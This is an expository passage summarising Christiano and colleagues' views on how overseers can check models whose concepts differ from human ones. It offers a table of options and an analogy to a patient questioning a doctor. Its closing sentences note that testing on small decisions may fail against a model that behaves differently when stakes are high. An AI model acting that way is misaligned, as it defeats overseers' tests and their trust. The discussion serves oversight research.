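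Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain how much of the difficulty came from mismatched concepts, and said it could be 50 per cent or 5 per cent. The mismatch they worried about most was a messy way of thinking with no short explanation, rather than a neat new theory of physics. People might not recognise the parts of such a way of thinking as concepts.

The overseer's options depend on how far the model's concepts are from human ones:

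| What the model relies on | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|
| A new connection between known concepts | Follow an explanation and check the steps |
| A new concept that people can learn | Study examples, then take a test on new cases |
| A concept beyond human grasp | Check the results, or ask about their effects in familiar terms |

Even in the last case, overseers may not need the concept. A patient who knows no biochemistry can still ask whether a drug will damage the liver. The answer is useful if the doctor is honest, and other patients' medical records can show whether the doctor's earlier answers were right. An overseer could likewise test a model's predictions on many small, reversible decisions before trusting it with larger ones. Such testing protects less well against a model that behaves differently when the stakes are high, or against harm that nobody can detect until it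 is too late to reverse.
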